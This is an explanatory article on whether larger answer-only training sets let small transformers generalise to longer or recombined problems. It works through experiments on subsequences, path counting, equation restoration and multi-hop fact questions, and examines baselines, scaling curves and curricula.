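# Can more training data make answer-only training generalise to shifted tasks?

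## Answer-only training and how generalisation is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word, a number or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions, then performs a calculation at each position. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage on examples of a particular task. Many experiments on generalisation skip pretraining and train small transformers from random initial settings, so that the researchers know all the data the model was trained on.

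Answer-only training gives a model questions paired with final answers but no working. It is also called direct, Q-A or no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) training. It avoids the expense of collecting written steps, and a model that answers at once is quicker to run. But such models often score near 100% on new problems like those in training and far lower when the problems change. Whether a larger training set fixes this depends a good deal on how the set is enlarged and how the problems change.

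### One problem in two formats

The longest increasing subsequence problem is to keep as many numbers from a list as possible, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 48 49 26 47, from which one can keep at most two numbers (48 and 49, or 26 and 47).

| Format | Question | Reasoning trace | Answer |
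|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training | 48 49 26 47 | none | 2 |
| Trace training | 48 49 26 47 | 48 follows nothing: length 1, best so far 1. 49 follows 48: length 2, best so far 2. 26 follows nothing: length 1, best so far 2. 47 follows 26: length 2, best so far 2. | 2 |

The trace here puts into words what the original data set writes in a compact code.

During training the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how little of that probability went to the correct one. In the form that Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, use, it is an average over the k tokens that the model has to predict (apart from a cap on very large values):

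loss = −(1/k) × the sum of log p(correct token, given the question and the correct tokens before it)

For the answer-only example, k is 1 and the loss is −log p(2). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and at 0.99 the loss is 0.01. The loss depends only on this probability, so a model that finds the subsequence and one that has only learned that short lists usually have the answer 2 can do equally well on this example. Only examples where the two rules give different answers can distinguish the two models.

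In trace training, the average also covers every token of the trace. A model that assigns more probability to the wrong step "49 follows nothing" has a higher loss there, even if it would still have reached the final 2. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct trace so far, which is called teacher forcing. At test time it continues from its own tokens, so an early error can carry through to the answer. An answer-only model has no written trace in which to make such errors, but it must compute a one-token answer in a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through the layers.

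Papers differ in how they compute the loss and count examples. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) computes the loss over all tokens, including those in the question. Liang and colleagues count a problem with L steps as L examples when matching data set sizes, so about 1,660 three-step problems count the same as 5,000 one-step problems.

### Accuracy, gap and scaling curve

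In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems drawn in the same way as the training problems, but new, since a model can memorise the old ones. For decades, the standard test in language processing was to split the data at random into a training part and a test part (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). Shifted accuracy, which papers usually call out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, is the same measure on problems drawn differently, such as lists of ten numbers after training on lists of four. The generalisation gap is in-distribution accuracy minus shifted accuracy, for one model at one training-set size.

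Learning theory has an older use for the same phrase, and Liang and colleagues follow it: there the gap is the expected loss on the training distribution minus the average loss on the training examples themselves. Standard theory shows that gap shrinking as the sample grows. It offers no such assurance about shifted accuracy, and a bound from Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, makes the difference visible. With probability at least 1 − δ,

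expected test loss ≤ average training loss + 2B × TV + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when training and test problems come from the same distribution and 1 when the two sets have no problem in common. Only the last term shrinks with n. (Strictly, the bound applies to a model chosen before the sample is drawn. A trained model needs a further term for how flexible it is.) Lists of four and lists of ten never coincide, so TV is 1 and the middle term alone exceeds the largest possible loss. The inequality then holds however well or badly the model does, so it can't be used to predict failure either. The bound also doesn't depend on whether one rule solves both kinds of list, so finding out whether a model generalises from one to the other takes experiments.

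The usual experiment produces a scaling curve, which plots accuracy against the number of distinct training examples, often in powers of ten. In-distribution and shifted accuracy each get a curve, and the gap is the vertical distance between them. The invented numbers below show one in-distribution curve with three possible shifted curves.

| Distinct training examples | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy, case A | Shifted accuracy, case B | Shifted accuracy, case C |
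|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 98% | 69% | 12% |

In case A, the gap closes from 30 points to 20 to 1. In case B, it stays at 30, although shifted accuracy rises by 59 points. In case C, it widens from 30 to 68 to 87, although shifted accuracy never falls. Reporting only the gaps would hide most of what happened in B and C.

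A small gap can also mean that the model does poorly on both familiar and shifted problems. A model that scores 12% on familiar problems and 10% on shifted ones has a gap of only 2 points. Wang, Huang and colleagues report an answer-only gap of 0.37 on one equation-solving task and 0.83 on the subsequence task. The equation gap is smaller only because in-distribution accuracy was already low, at 0.39, and accuracy on the shifted equations was 0.02.

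### Scores that need no skill

Chance level is the score from picking at random among the possible answers. Each question in Yao and colleagues' larger data set has 100 candidate answers, so chance is 1%. With the smallest training sets, their models score only 2.0% and 2.5% on the harder questions, so they have learned very little about how to answer them.

The constant-guess baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer, and it can be much higher. Four different numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, and in 13 of them the longest increasing subsequence has length 2. Always answering 2 therefore scores 54% if every order is equally likely. With ten numbers, it is right for fewer than 1 in 200 lists. A model that had learned only to answer 2 would show a generalisation gap of more than 50 points, even though it had no reasoning that could fail to generalise. The most common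 answer can change with the shift, so each test set needs its own baseline.

Real models do settle on constant answers. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers to multiply two integers and give the remainder after division by 67. Chance is about 1.5%. Models that saw fresh examples throughout ended up always answering 0 and scored about 3%, because 0 is roughly twice as common as any other remainder. A constant answer can score much higher on greatest common divisors, since about 61% of random pairs of integers have 1 as theirs. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) found that models reading numbers in base 211 or base 997 scored 61.3% on random pairs, a result that might be more easily mistaken for partial learning. On a balanced test, with every divisor from 1 to 100 equally common, they got only one of the hundred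 divisors right.

### Three meanings of "more data"

More data can mean more distinct examples, more passes over the same examples, or more variety, that is, more different kinds of problem.

Charton and Kempe distinguish the data budget, the number of distinct examples, from the training budget, the total number of examples the model processes, including repeats. The distinction matters even without any shift. On the remainder task, with the training budget held at 600 million, average accuracy was 4.4% with 10 million distinct examples, 59.5% with 50 million (each seen about 12 times) and 5.4% with 100 million (each seen about six times). A scaling curve drawn from these runs would rise and then collapse, because at that training budget the largest dataset is repeated too few times.

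Other experiments vary either the number of distinct questions or the length of training, and hold the other fixed. Yao and colleagues raised the number of questions while keeping training at 20,000 steps for all but one of their tasks, so the model made fewer passes over the larger sets, and any gain came despite this. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, kept the data fixed and trained for longer. When their model had fitted its training set, its best accuracy on new in-distribution questions was 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was close to 100%. Such late improvement is called grokking.

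Repeating training data doesn't always help. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that the first few passes are each worth about as much as fresh data. The benefit then levels off, and it does so later for larger data sets. In language models, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that each further pass adds more than the last to the gap between the model's loss and the loss expected from fresh text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that many passes over fewer traces beat few passes over more traces when the number of training updates is fixed. These findings can all be true because the tasks and measures differ. For example, the two language-model studies measure prediction loss and accuracy on later tasks, respectively. A scaling curve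 is hard to interpret without knowing how many passes over the data were used for each point.

The variety of a training set is also separate from its size. A million lists of four numbers and a million lists of four to sixteen numbers are equally large training sets, but the second is more varied. Liang and colleagues deliberately vary the mix of problems while keeping the total at about 5,000 steps, using one-step problems, three-step problems, or a mixture of three-step and five-step problems. Most experiments don't control for variety. A larger random sample usually contains more kinds of problem as well as more problems, so when results are plotted only against size, gains from variety can look like gains from size.

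### Four kinds of shift

Two of the common shifts concern facts. An atomic fact is a single stored relation, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". A multi-hop question requires looking up several atomic facts in sequence, and a k-hop question requires looking up k of them.

- New combinations of known facts. The models of Yao and colleagues read every atomic fact, along with a sample of questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test asks other questions built from the same stock of facts.
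- Facts never used in a multi-step training question. Wang, Yue and colleagues reserve 5% of their atomic facts for this. Suppose the reserved facts include that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. The model reads each one singly, no training question chains reserved facts together, and the test asks for the year in which Barack's wife was born.
- New sequences of known operations. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, use operations on strings of letters, such as sorting them, keeping only the vowels, or returning the commonest letter. The model learns from some orderings of the operations and meets others in the test.
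- Longer problems. In one condition Liang and colleagues train on chains of three operations and test on chains of five, seven and nine.

Some tests fall between these. Wang, Huang and colleagues train on lists of four and sixteen numbers and test on lists of ten, a new length within the training range.

Papers disagree on which of these count as out of distribution (OOD). Wang, Yue and colleagues count new combinations of facts as in-distribution if training questions already chained those facts, and use "OOD" only for facts that no training question chained. Liang and colleagues use "compositional OOD" when training covers every step of a task but not the whole task. Zhao and colleagues put new combinations in a separate class between in-distribution and OOD. Pruthi and colleagues treat unseen sequences as OOD but argue that many of them are equivalent to sequences seen in training. Sorting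 a word and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the most common letter and then sorting, so a model that has learned one order already has the answers to the other. They therefore count a sequence as new only when its overall function, from input to final output, is new. Hupkes and colleagues, who classified more than 400 papers, found "no real agreement" on which kind of generalisation matters.

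The choice of test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. The transformer in the grokking experiment reached nearly 100% on new combinations of facts but stayed at zero on facts that no training question had chained. A paper that ran only the first test and called it OOD would report success, while one that ran only the second would report complete failure. Pruthi and colleagues describe a similar problem in work on sequences of operations. An earlier study had found limited but real success for answer-only models, which they think probably came from averaging scores on trained and untrained sequences, and from mixing tests at the trained length with tests at other lengths, using "do nothing" operations as padding.

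## An experiment with up to ten million question-answer pairs

The subsequence problem above comes from an experiment on how the amount of training data affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained models on problems of two sizes, tested them on a size in between, and raised the number of answer-only examples to as many as ten million. Accuracy came close to 100% on the trained sizes but levelled off at about 30% on the size in between.

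Wang and colleagues released this work as a preprint in February 2025 and narrowed its conclusion when they published it at the Conference on Parsimony and Learning in March 2026. They had recommended reasoning traces for "real-world distributional shifts" in the preprint's abstract, but changed this to multi-step reasoning under "structural" shifts in the published one. The narrower wording fits the experiments better, because every shift they tested changes the size of an artificial problem.

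### The three tasks

For the longest increasing subsequence task, the training lists have four or sixteen numbers and the test lists have ten. Here is a list of the test length:

12 40 7 23 31 5 44 28 36 19

One can solve it by going from left to right and finding, for each number, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there. This is one more than the greatest length found for any smaller number before it, or 1 if there are none. The lengths here are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 4, 3, 4 and 2, so the answer is the highest of these, 4 (12, 23, 31 and 44, for instance).

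In path counting, a walker starts at position 0 and moves forward one, two or three positions at a time. The question lists which positions are open (1) and which are forbidden (0), and asks how many different routes lead to the last position. The number of routes to an open position is the sum of the numbers for the three positions before it. A forbidden position has no routes. Wang and colleagues work through the pattern 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0:

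| Position | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open? | – | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Routes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last position is forbidden, so the answer is 0. If the question had stopped at position 7, the answer would have been 2. The training problems have 20 or 40 positions and the test problems have 30.

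In equation restoration, the model must work out the linear relation between named quantities from a few observations and apply it to a new case. In one example, there are 6 condors when there is 1 cheetah and 12 condors when there are 3 cheetahs, and the question is how many condors there are when there are 5 cheetahs. Two extra cheetahs go with six extra condors, so the relation is condors = 3 × cheetahs + 3, and the answer is 18.

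Harder versions have more quantities or more equations. For example, an equation linking four quantities has four unknown coefficients, so finding them takes four observations and means solving four simultaneous equations. A person would need paper for this, but an answer-only model has to do it without writing anything down.

### Models and grading

For the first two tasks, Wang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch. These had six layers and 16 attention heads (the parallel channels through which one position draws on others), and used 256 or 512 numbers to represent each token. For the equations, which are in English, they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small pretrained language model from Microsoft.

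Training lasted one epoch, or one pass over the data, so a model with a larger training set also trained for longer. In Charton and Kempe's terms, the data budget and the training budget rose together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of longer training.

The grading differed between the two formats. For an answer-only model, Wang and colleagues checked only the final token before the end marker. For a trace-trained model they also checked intermediate results, so that a lucky final answer after faulty working would not count. If a trace-trained model had to get all of these tokens right, its test was the stricter one, and its advantage in the results is if anything too small. (The description would also fit an average over the checked tokens, which would be more lenient.)

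### Results on each task

The main results are below. "Familiar" means in-distribution accuracy.

| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Answer-only: familiar | Answer-only: shifted | Answer-only: gap | Trace: familiar | Trace: shifted | Trace: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | 20 and 40 positions | 30 positions | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 4 and 16 numbers | 10 numbers | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.245 |
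| Equations, number of equations varies | 2 quantities, 1 equation; 4 quantities, 3 equations | 3 quantities, 2 equations | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.959 | 0.041 |
| Equations, one equation throughout | 2 quantities, 1 equation; 4 quantities, 1 equation | 3 quantities, 1 equation | 0.49 | 0.126 | 0.364 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.045 |

Wang and colleagues describe answer-only accuracy on familiar problems as near-perfect, but in this table that is true only of the subsequence task. The average over the four rows is 67%, although a summary chart in the same paper shows about 80%.

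The equation gaps are small because the answer-only models did poorly even on familiar problems. Dividing shifted accuracy by in-distribution accuracy roughly corrects for this. By this measure, the answer-only models kept about 25% of their accuracy on path counting, 14% on subsequences, 5% on the equation problems where the number of equations varies, and 26% on the other equation problems. The 5% comes from the task with nearly the smallest gap, but it is unreliable because both scores are low (the shifted score is 0.02), so a small change in either could change the ratio a lot. The subsequence and path-counting results are better evidence because the models had clearly learned to solve those problems at the trained sizes.

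Traces helped on every task but did not close the gap on the first two. Even with complete traces, the models got a quarter of the ten-number lists wrong. The table has only one figure per condition and no spread between runs, which matters because small transformers trained from different random seeds can differ a good deal on unfamiliar lengths.

Wang and colleagues also tested a wider range of problem lengths. Answer-only accuracy fell below 0.2 on both the subsequence and path-counting tasks away from the trained lengths. They say the trace-trained models stayed above 0.8 across lengths, slightly higher than the 0.75 in the table.

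### The scaling curves

Wang and colleagues plotted scaling curves only for subsequences and path counting, so the ten-million figure applies only to these two tasks. In-distribution accuracy kept rising with more answer-only data until it was nearly perfect. Accuracy on shifted tasks rose early and then levelled off. At ten million examples it was about 30%, roughly 70 points below in-distribution accuracy.

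That is somewhat better than the 14% and 21% in the table, so the extra data may have helped a little. The comparison is rough, because it isn't clear how many examples the models in the table had. On path counting, the gap between familiar and shifted problems probably grew from 62 points to around 70, because accuracy on familiar problems improved more than accuracy on shifted ones.

The range of training sizes is also unclear. Wang and colleagues give it as 1,000 to 30,000 examples when describing their method, but their conclusion mentions 100,000, and the abstract and the discussion of the curves give ten million. These figures could describe different sets of runs. But a curve with many points up to 30,000 and one at ten million would be much weaker evidence of a plateau than a curve with points spread evenly up to ten million. The result reported at ten million examples does support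 the simpler claim that this many were not enough.

Models trained on complete traces did better with far less data. With 1,000 to 10,000 examples, at most a thousandth of the largest answer-only set, they reached a shifted accuracy of 0.55 to 0.75, and they kept improving as the data grew.

Counting examples overstates the difference, because each trace contains many tokens to learn from. A trace in the compact code that Wang and colleagues use has perhaps 50 tokens for a list of four numbers and a few hundred for a list of sixteen. Ten thousand such traces would contain a million or two tokens, compared with ten million tokens for the same number of one-token answers. The trace-trained models would still have learned more from less data, but with five or ten times fewer tokens rather than the thousandfold difference in examples.

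The experiment also made only one pass over the data, so it doesn't show whether much longer training would bring a late improvement, as it did in the grokking experiment described earlier.

However, many passes over the training data do not guarantee that answer-only training will succeed, even on familiar problems. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, trained answer-only models on a million subsequence problems for 100 epochs. The lists had 50, 80 or 100 numbers, with a separate training set for each length, and there was no shift between training and test. Accuracy still fell sharply as the lists got longer, while three-layer models trained on traces were almost perfect at every length. Wang and colleagues used lists short enough for answer-only training to succeed on familiar problems, which makes its later failure on ten numbers easier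 to interpret.

### Traces with missing steps

Wang and colleagues also trained models on incomplete traces, keeping each step with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. They call these percentages dropout rates, although their 100% condition keeps every step. Shifted accuracy rose with the share of steps kept. Models trained with 70% of the steps did much better than answer-only models, while those trained with 30% or 50% did clearly worse than models trained on complete traces. In preliminary runs, removing a fixed portion of each trace also hurt shifted accuracy considerably, so the main experiments used random removal.

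They attribute the pattern to overlap between problems of different lengths. The first ten steps for a sixteen-number list are also a complete solution for its first ten numbers, and removing steps breaks up that overlap.

They also offer a formula for the damage. Suppose that a model always gets a fully trained step right, and gets a step that was missing from training right with probability 1 − ε. With l missing steps, all of which it needs,

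accuracy = (1 − ε)^l

If ε is 0.1, three missing steps bring accuracy down to 73% and seven bring it down to 48%. The formula illustrates how small errors compound, but it does not describe the experiment closely. It treats the steps as independent, whereas each step in a subsequence trace uses the results of earlier ones. It also assumes that some steps never appear in training. With random removal, every kind of step appears in many examples, but the traces jump unpredictably from one step to a later one, and the model may learn to jump in the same way. If Wang and colleagues graded intermediate results here too, a model that skipped a step could lose marks for that alone.

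Missing steps seem to do less harm when there is no shift. Feng and colleagues left out a step and corrupted a token in 30% of their arithmetic training data, and a three-layer model still scored above 95%. This is milder than removing 30% of all steps, so the two results don't conflict.

What a step contains mattered as well. In the equation task, the complete traces list the relevant variables and equations again just before using them. Wang and colleagues call this a recap, and compared traces with and without it:

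| Equation task | Recap: familiar | Recap: shifted | No recap: familiar | No recap: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equations varies | 0.974 | 0.947 | 0.436 | 0.126 |
| One equation throughout | 0.997 | 0.952 | 0.638 | 0.558 |

In the first row, a model trained on traces without the recap scores only slightly higher than the answer-only model's 0.39 and 0.02. Most of the benefit of traces on that task therefore depends on the model having the quantities it needs close to where it uses them. In the second row, traces without a recap still raise shifted accuracy from 0.126 to 0.558.

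### What a constant guess would score

It is tempting to read 30% on ten-number lists as a sign that the model has learned about a third of the skill. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often each answer is correct. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they draw their lists. If all orderings of distinct numbers are equally likely, one can count the orderings that give each answer:

| Longest increasing subsequence | Lists of 4 (training) | Lists of 10 (test) | Lists of 16 (training) |
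|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 54% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 38% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 4% | 44% | 8% |
| 5 | – | 30% | 33% |
| 6 | – | 8% | 36% |
| 7 or more | – | 1% | 23% |

Ten distinct numbers have 3,628,800 orderings, and in 1,604,098 of them the longest increasing subsequence has length 4. Always answering 4 would therefore score 44%, compared with 14% in the main results and 30% at ten million examples.

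This baseline applies only if the lists are random. The numbers come from a range of 50, so some lists may contain repeats, but these would change the percentages only slightly. Building the lists differently could change the percentages a lot. Feng and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues drew on, joined several increasing runs and inserted other numbers at random. If Wang and colleagues did something similar, the most common answer may not be 4, and a constant guess could score more or less than 44%.

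If the baseline does apply, a score below it would mean that accuracy alone gives no evidence of skill on the new length, since a rule that ignores the list does better. The model could still have learned something useful. For example, a model that always found the right length and then added one would score 0%, despite having solved nearly the whole problem.

It would also point to another possible cause of the failure. The most common answer for lists of ten is 4, which makes up only 4% and 8% of answers at the two training lengths. A model that relies partly on how often each answer occurred in training would tend to avoid 4, and so would do badly on the largest group of test lists. Some of the lost accuracy could then come from the change in answer frequencies rather than the change in calculation length. The accuracy figures can't separate the two.

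Always answering 5 would score 30%, which is also where the curve levels off. This may well be a coincidence, since only three answers are at all common and a model could reach 30% in many other ways. Counting the answers the model gave would help to show whether it was always answering 5, as would a test with equal numbers of lists for each answer, like the one Charton used for greatest common divisors.

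The same arithmetic supports one of the paper's positive findings. A model that always gave the most common answer for a list's length would score 54% on lists of four and 36% on lists of sixteen, or 45% on an equal mix. The answer-only model scored 97% on these familiar lengths, so it must have been using the numbers in the lists. But whatever calculation it had learned did not work reliably on lists of ten.

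For path counting, random patterns would give an even higher baseline. If each position were equally likely to be open or forbidden, about 95% of 30-position problems would have the answer 0, because the last position is forbidden or because three forbidden positions in a row block every route. Always answering 0 would score 88% on problems with 20 positions and 98% on those with 40. The answer-only model scored only 83% on familiar problems, and a trained model is unlikely to miss such an easy rule. The real patterns therefore probably have fewer forbidden positions, but one can't calculate the baseline without knowing how many.

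### More examples of the same two sizes

Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a test size between the two training sizes. Every number and position in a list of ten also appears in the training lists of sixteen, so the failure is more surprising than a failure on lists of forty would be, where some positions would be new to the model. However, answering after the tenth number is still new, because in training the model only has to answer after the fourth or the sixteenth.

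The experiment trained on only two list lengths, which limits what it can show about the effect of more data. Wang and colleagues point out that a transformer could detect which of the two lengths it has been given and apply a separate procedure for each. Such a model would do well on every training example, so training on ten million examples of the same two lengths would not push it towards a different approach. An answer-only set with lists of five, eight, twelve and fifteen numbers would make separate procedures less practical and might favour one that works for any length, but the experiment added many more examples without adding new lengths.

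For path counting, even the number of distinct examples grew by less than the total. A pattern of 20 positions, each open or forbidden, has only 2^20 (1,048,576) possible forms. If half of the ten million examples were this size, each pattern would appear about five times on average in the training set. The model could then answer many of the short "new" test problems from memory, unless Wang and colleagues had removed the duplicates. Patterns of 40 positions have about a trillion possible forms, so repeats would be rare. In the upper part of the curve, therefore, nearly all of the questions that were really new had 40 positions.

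## New questions that combine known facts

In the subsequence experiment, the extra training data never included lists of the test length. Answer-only training does far better when the test questions are new but rely on facts the model has already learned and take the same number of steps as the training questions. With enough data, accuracy on these questions rises from close to chance to 100%, but each additional step multiplies the amount of data needed.

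### From a few per cent to 100%

The clearest evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who invented people and the relations between them. Their larger data set has 500 people in five groups of 100, and 20 relations, such as instructor, teacher and advisor. The smaller one has 250 people in groups of 50, and 10 relations. Everyone has one instructor, one teacher and so on, picked at random from the next group up. Every training set includes a one-paragraph profile of each person that states all the facts about them.

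Every question starts from someone in the bottom group, so the answer to a two-hop question is in the third group and the answer to a four-hop question is in the fifth. For both types, chance accuracy is 1% in the larger data set and 2% in the smaller one.

Yao and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer, from random initial weights. In the main experiment, they trained each model on questions with a single number of hops and tested it on held-out questions with the same number. The base training set had 20,000 two-hop questions for the larger data set and 4,000 for the smaller one. For three and four hops, they tried the same number of questions and then multiples of it. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in per cent. A dash means there were too few possible questions for a training set of that size.

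| Data set | Hops | ×1 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 | ×20 | ×50 | ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (×1 = 4,000) | 2 | 99.8 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| | 3 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 99.9 | 100 | – | – | – |
| | 4 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Larger (×1 = 20,000) | 2 | 99.9 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| | 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 94.6 | 100 | – | – |
| | 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 100 |

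Accuracy rises abruptly. For four hops in the larger data set, increasing the number of questions from 20,000 to 1,000,000 raised accuracy only from 2.0% to 6.3%, but doubling it to 2,000,000 raised accuracy to 100%. A scaling curve that ended at 1,000,000 would have looked like a plateau, which is a reason to be cautious about any flat curve, including the one for subsequences.

Larger models needed about as much data as the smallest one. On the smaller data set, Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which has about 770 million parameters. Both scored 10% or 11% with 40,000 four-hop questions and over 99% with 80,000. A pretrained GPT-2 needed the same multiples of data as one trained from scratch on the larger data set and higher multiples on the smaller one, perhaps because it encodes positions differently and they had not tuned its settings. Each of these results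 comes from a single run.

The models may have found a way to answer without following the chain. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-authored by Yao, describes such a shortcut. Models trained on questions of up to 40 hops appeared to handle 80 hops, but they mostly inferred the answer from the last few relations in the question. This works because, in data like this, many chains can end at the same person once they are long enough.

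The shortcut can't explain success at four hops. With 100 people in each group and random relations, two different starting people lead to the same answer after four hops only about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴), so a model that ignored who the question was about would get most answers wrong. Yao and colleagues also found traces of each intermediate person inside the network, and replacing them with traces from another question made the right answer less likely.

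### What each extra hop costs

The number of possible questions is the number of starting people multiplied by the number of relations once for each hop. In the larger data set that is 100 × 20² = 40,000 for two hops, 100 × 20³ = 800,000 for three and 100 × 20⁴ = 16,000,000 for four. Yao and colleagues count a task as learned when test accuracy is above 80%, which gives the following thresholds:

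| Data set | Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest that succeeded | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | none tried | 4,000 | 80% |
| | 3 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| | 4 | 500,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | none tried | 20,000 | 50% |
| | 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| | 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

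In the larger data set, the training set the model needs grows tenfold with each added hop. The number of possible questions grows twentyfold, so the share the model must see halves each time. At four hops, the model answers 14 million questions it has never seen, which it could not do by memorising. But it had to train on two million questions about 100 people to do this.

The tenfold figure is approximate. Yao and colleagues tried only one training size for two hops, so the minimum could be well below 20,000. The three-hop threshold is between 100,000 and 200,000, and the four-hop threshold is between one and two million, so the increase from three hops to four could be between fivefold and twentyfold. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Their results fit that description but can't confirm it, because they cover only three hop counts and leave the two-hop minimum unknown.

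The thresholds also depend on how long the models trained (40,000 steps for four hops on the larger data set, 20,000 otherwise), so some models that failed might have succeeded with more training. In the three-hop runs, models learned faster with more distinct questions. A model with 400,000 questions reached 100% by step 5,000, when one with 200,000 was still at about 10%.

### Combinations of relations

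Adding a hop makes the model chain one more fact and multiplies the number of possible relation sequences by 20. To find out which matters more, Yao and colleagues kept the questions at four hops but restricted the relations that could appear at the first two. With a single relation allowed at each of those hops, the model learned the task from 20,000 questions, a hundredth of the usual number. As they allowed 2, 5, 10 and then all 20 relations, the number of questions needed rose rapidly. They conclude that the model needs more data mainly because there are more combinations.

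The restricted task has as many possible questions as the ordinary two-hop task (100 × 1 × 1 × 20 × 20 = 40,000), and the same training set was enough for both. But the restriction may also shorten the chain. If the first two relations never change, the model can learn 100 direct links, one from each starting person to the person two hops away. A four-hop question then needs three lookups instead of four. The test therefore shows that having fewer combinations reduces the training data needed, but it doesn't fully separate this effect from that of having fewer facts to chain.

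Counting how often each fact appears gives some further support for their explanation. Every question uses one fact at each hop, and each hop has 2,000 facts to draw on (100 people with 20 relations each). A set of 20,000 questions therefore uses each fact about ten times per hop on average, whether the questions have two hops or four. Ten uses were enough for the two-hop model, but the four-hop model needed about a thousand, so practice with every fact in the right place in the chain is not sufficient.

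*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment with 2,048 entities. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations grew, while models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect even with four hops and 16 relations. That paper attributes the failure to the size of the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token, which would have to grow with the number of relation sequences. Size can't have been the limit for Yao and colleagues, because the same network failed with one million questions and succeeded with two million. (They do prove, under an assumption about attention, that the number of layers has to grow with the number of hops.)

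### Easier questions first

Real training data would usually contain shorter questions alongside the longer ones. Yao and colleagues tried two ways to use them. In mixed learning, the model trained on questions with every number of hops from the start. In curriculum learning, it started with two-hop questions, and later stages added three-hop and then four-hop ones. Both methods used the same easier questions and the same total number of steps. The test excluded any question that contained one of the easier training questions.

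| Data set | Hops | Easier questions added | Longest questions needed: no easier ones | Longest questions needed: mixed | Longest questions needed: curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 3 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| | 4 | 24,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Larger | 3 | 32,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| | 4 | 132,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

With 100,000 four-hop questions from the larger data set, the curriculum reached 100% and mixing reached 3.7%. Both models trained on the same questions, and only their training schedules differed, mainly in the order of the questions. The curriculum also restarted the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) at every stage, which may have contributed to the gap.

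The reduction in data is smaller when all the questions are counted. The curriculum model was trained on 232,000 in total, about a ninth of the two million it would have needed without the curriculum. The four-hop questions alone were a twentieth of that two million. The model still needed more questions as the number of hops grew, from 40,000 three-hop questions to 100,000 four-hop ones.

Theory gives a reason to expect easier examples to help. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a task that alternates k lookups in the prompt with k lookups in memory, each among N items. Their learner gets only approximate averages over the data, which is a common model of gradient-based training. With only k-step examples, it needs either at least N^(ck) of these averages, for some constant c, or averages with an error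 no larger than N^(−ck). Averaging over n examples typically leaves an error of about 1/√n, so by this rule of thumb either the computation or the amount of data grows exponentially with k.

They also prove that a transformer can learn the task from an amount of data that grows only polynomially if the training set includes easier examples. The proof holds whether the examples are introduced in stages or mixed together, whereas mixing did little for Yao and colleagues on the larger data set. The results are compatible because the proof concerns a simplified transformer with a specially designed training procedure, and a polynomial amount of data can still be large.

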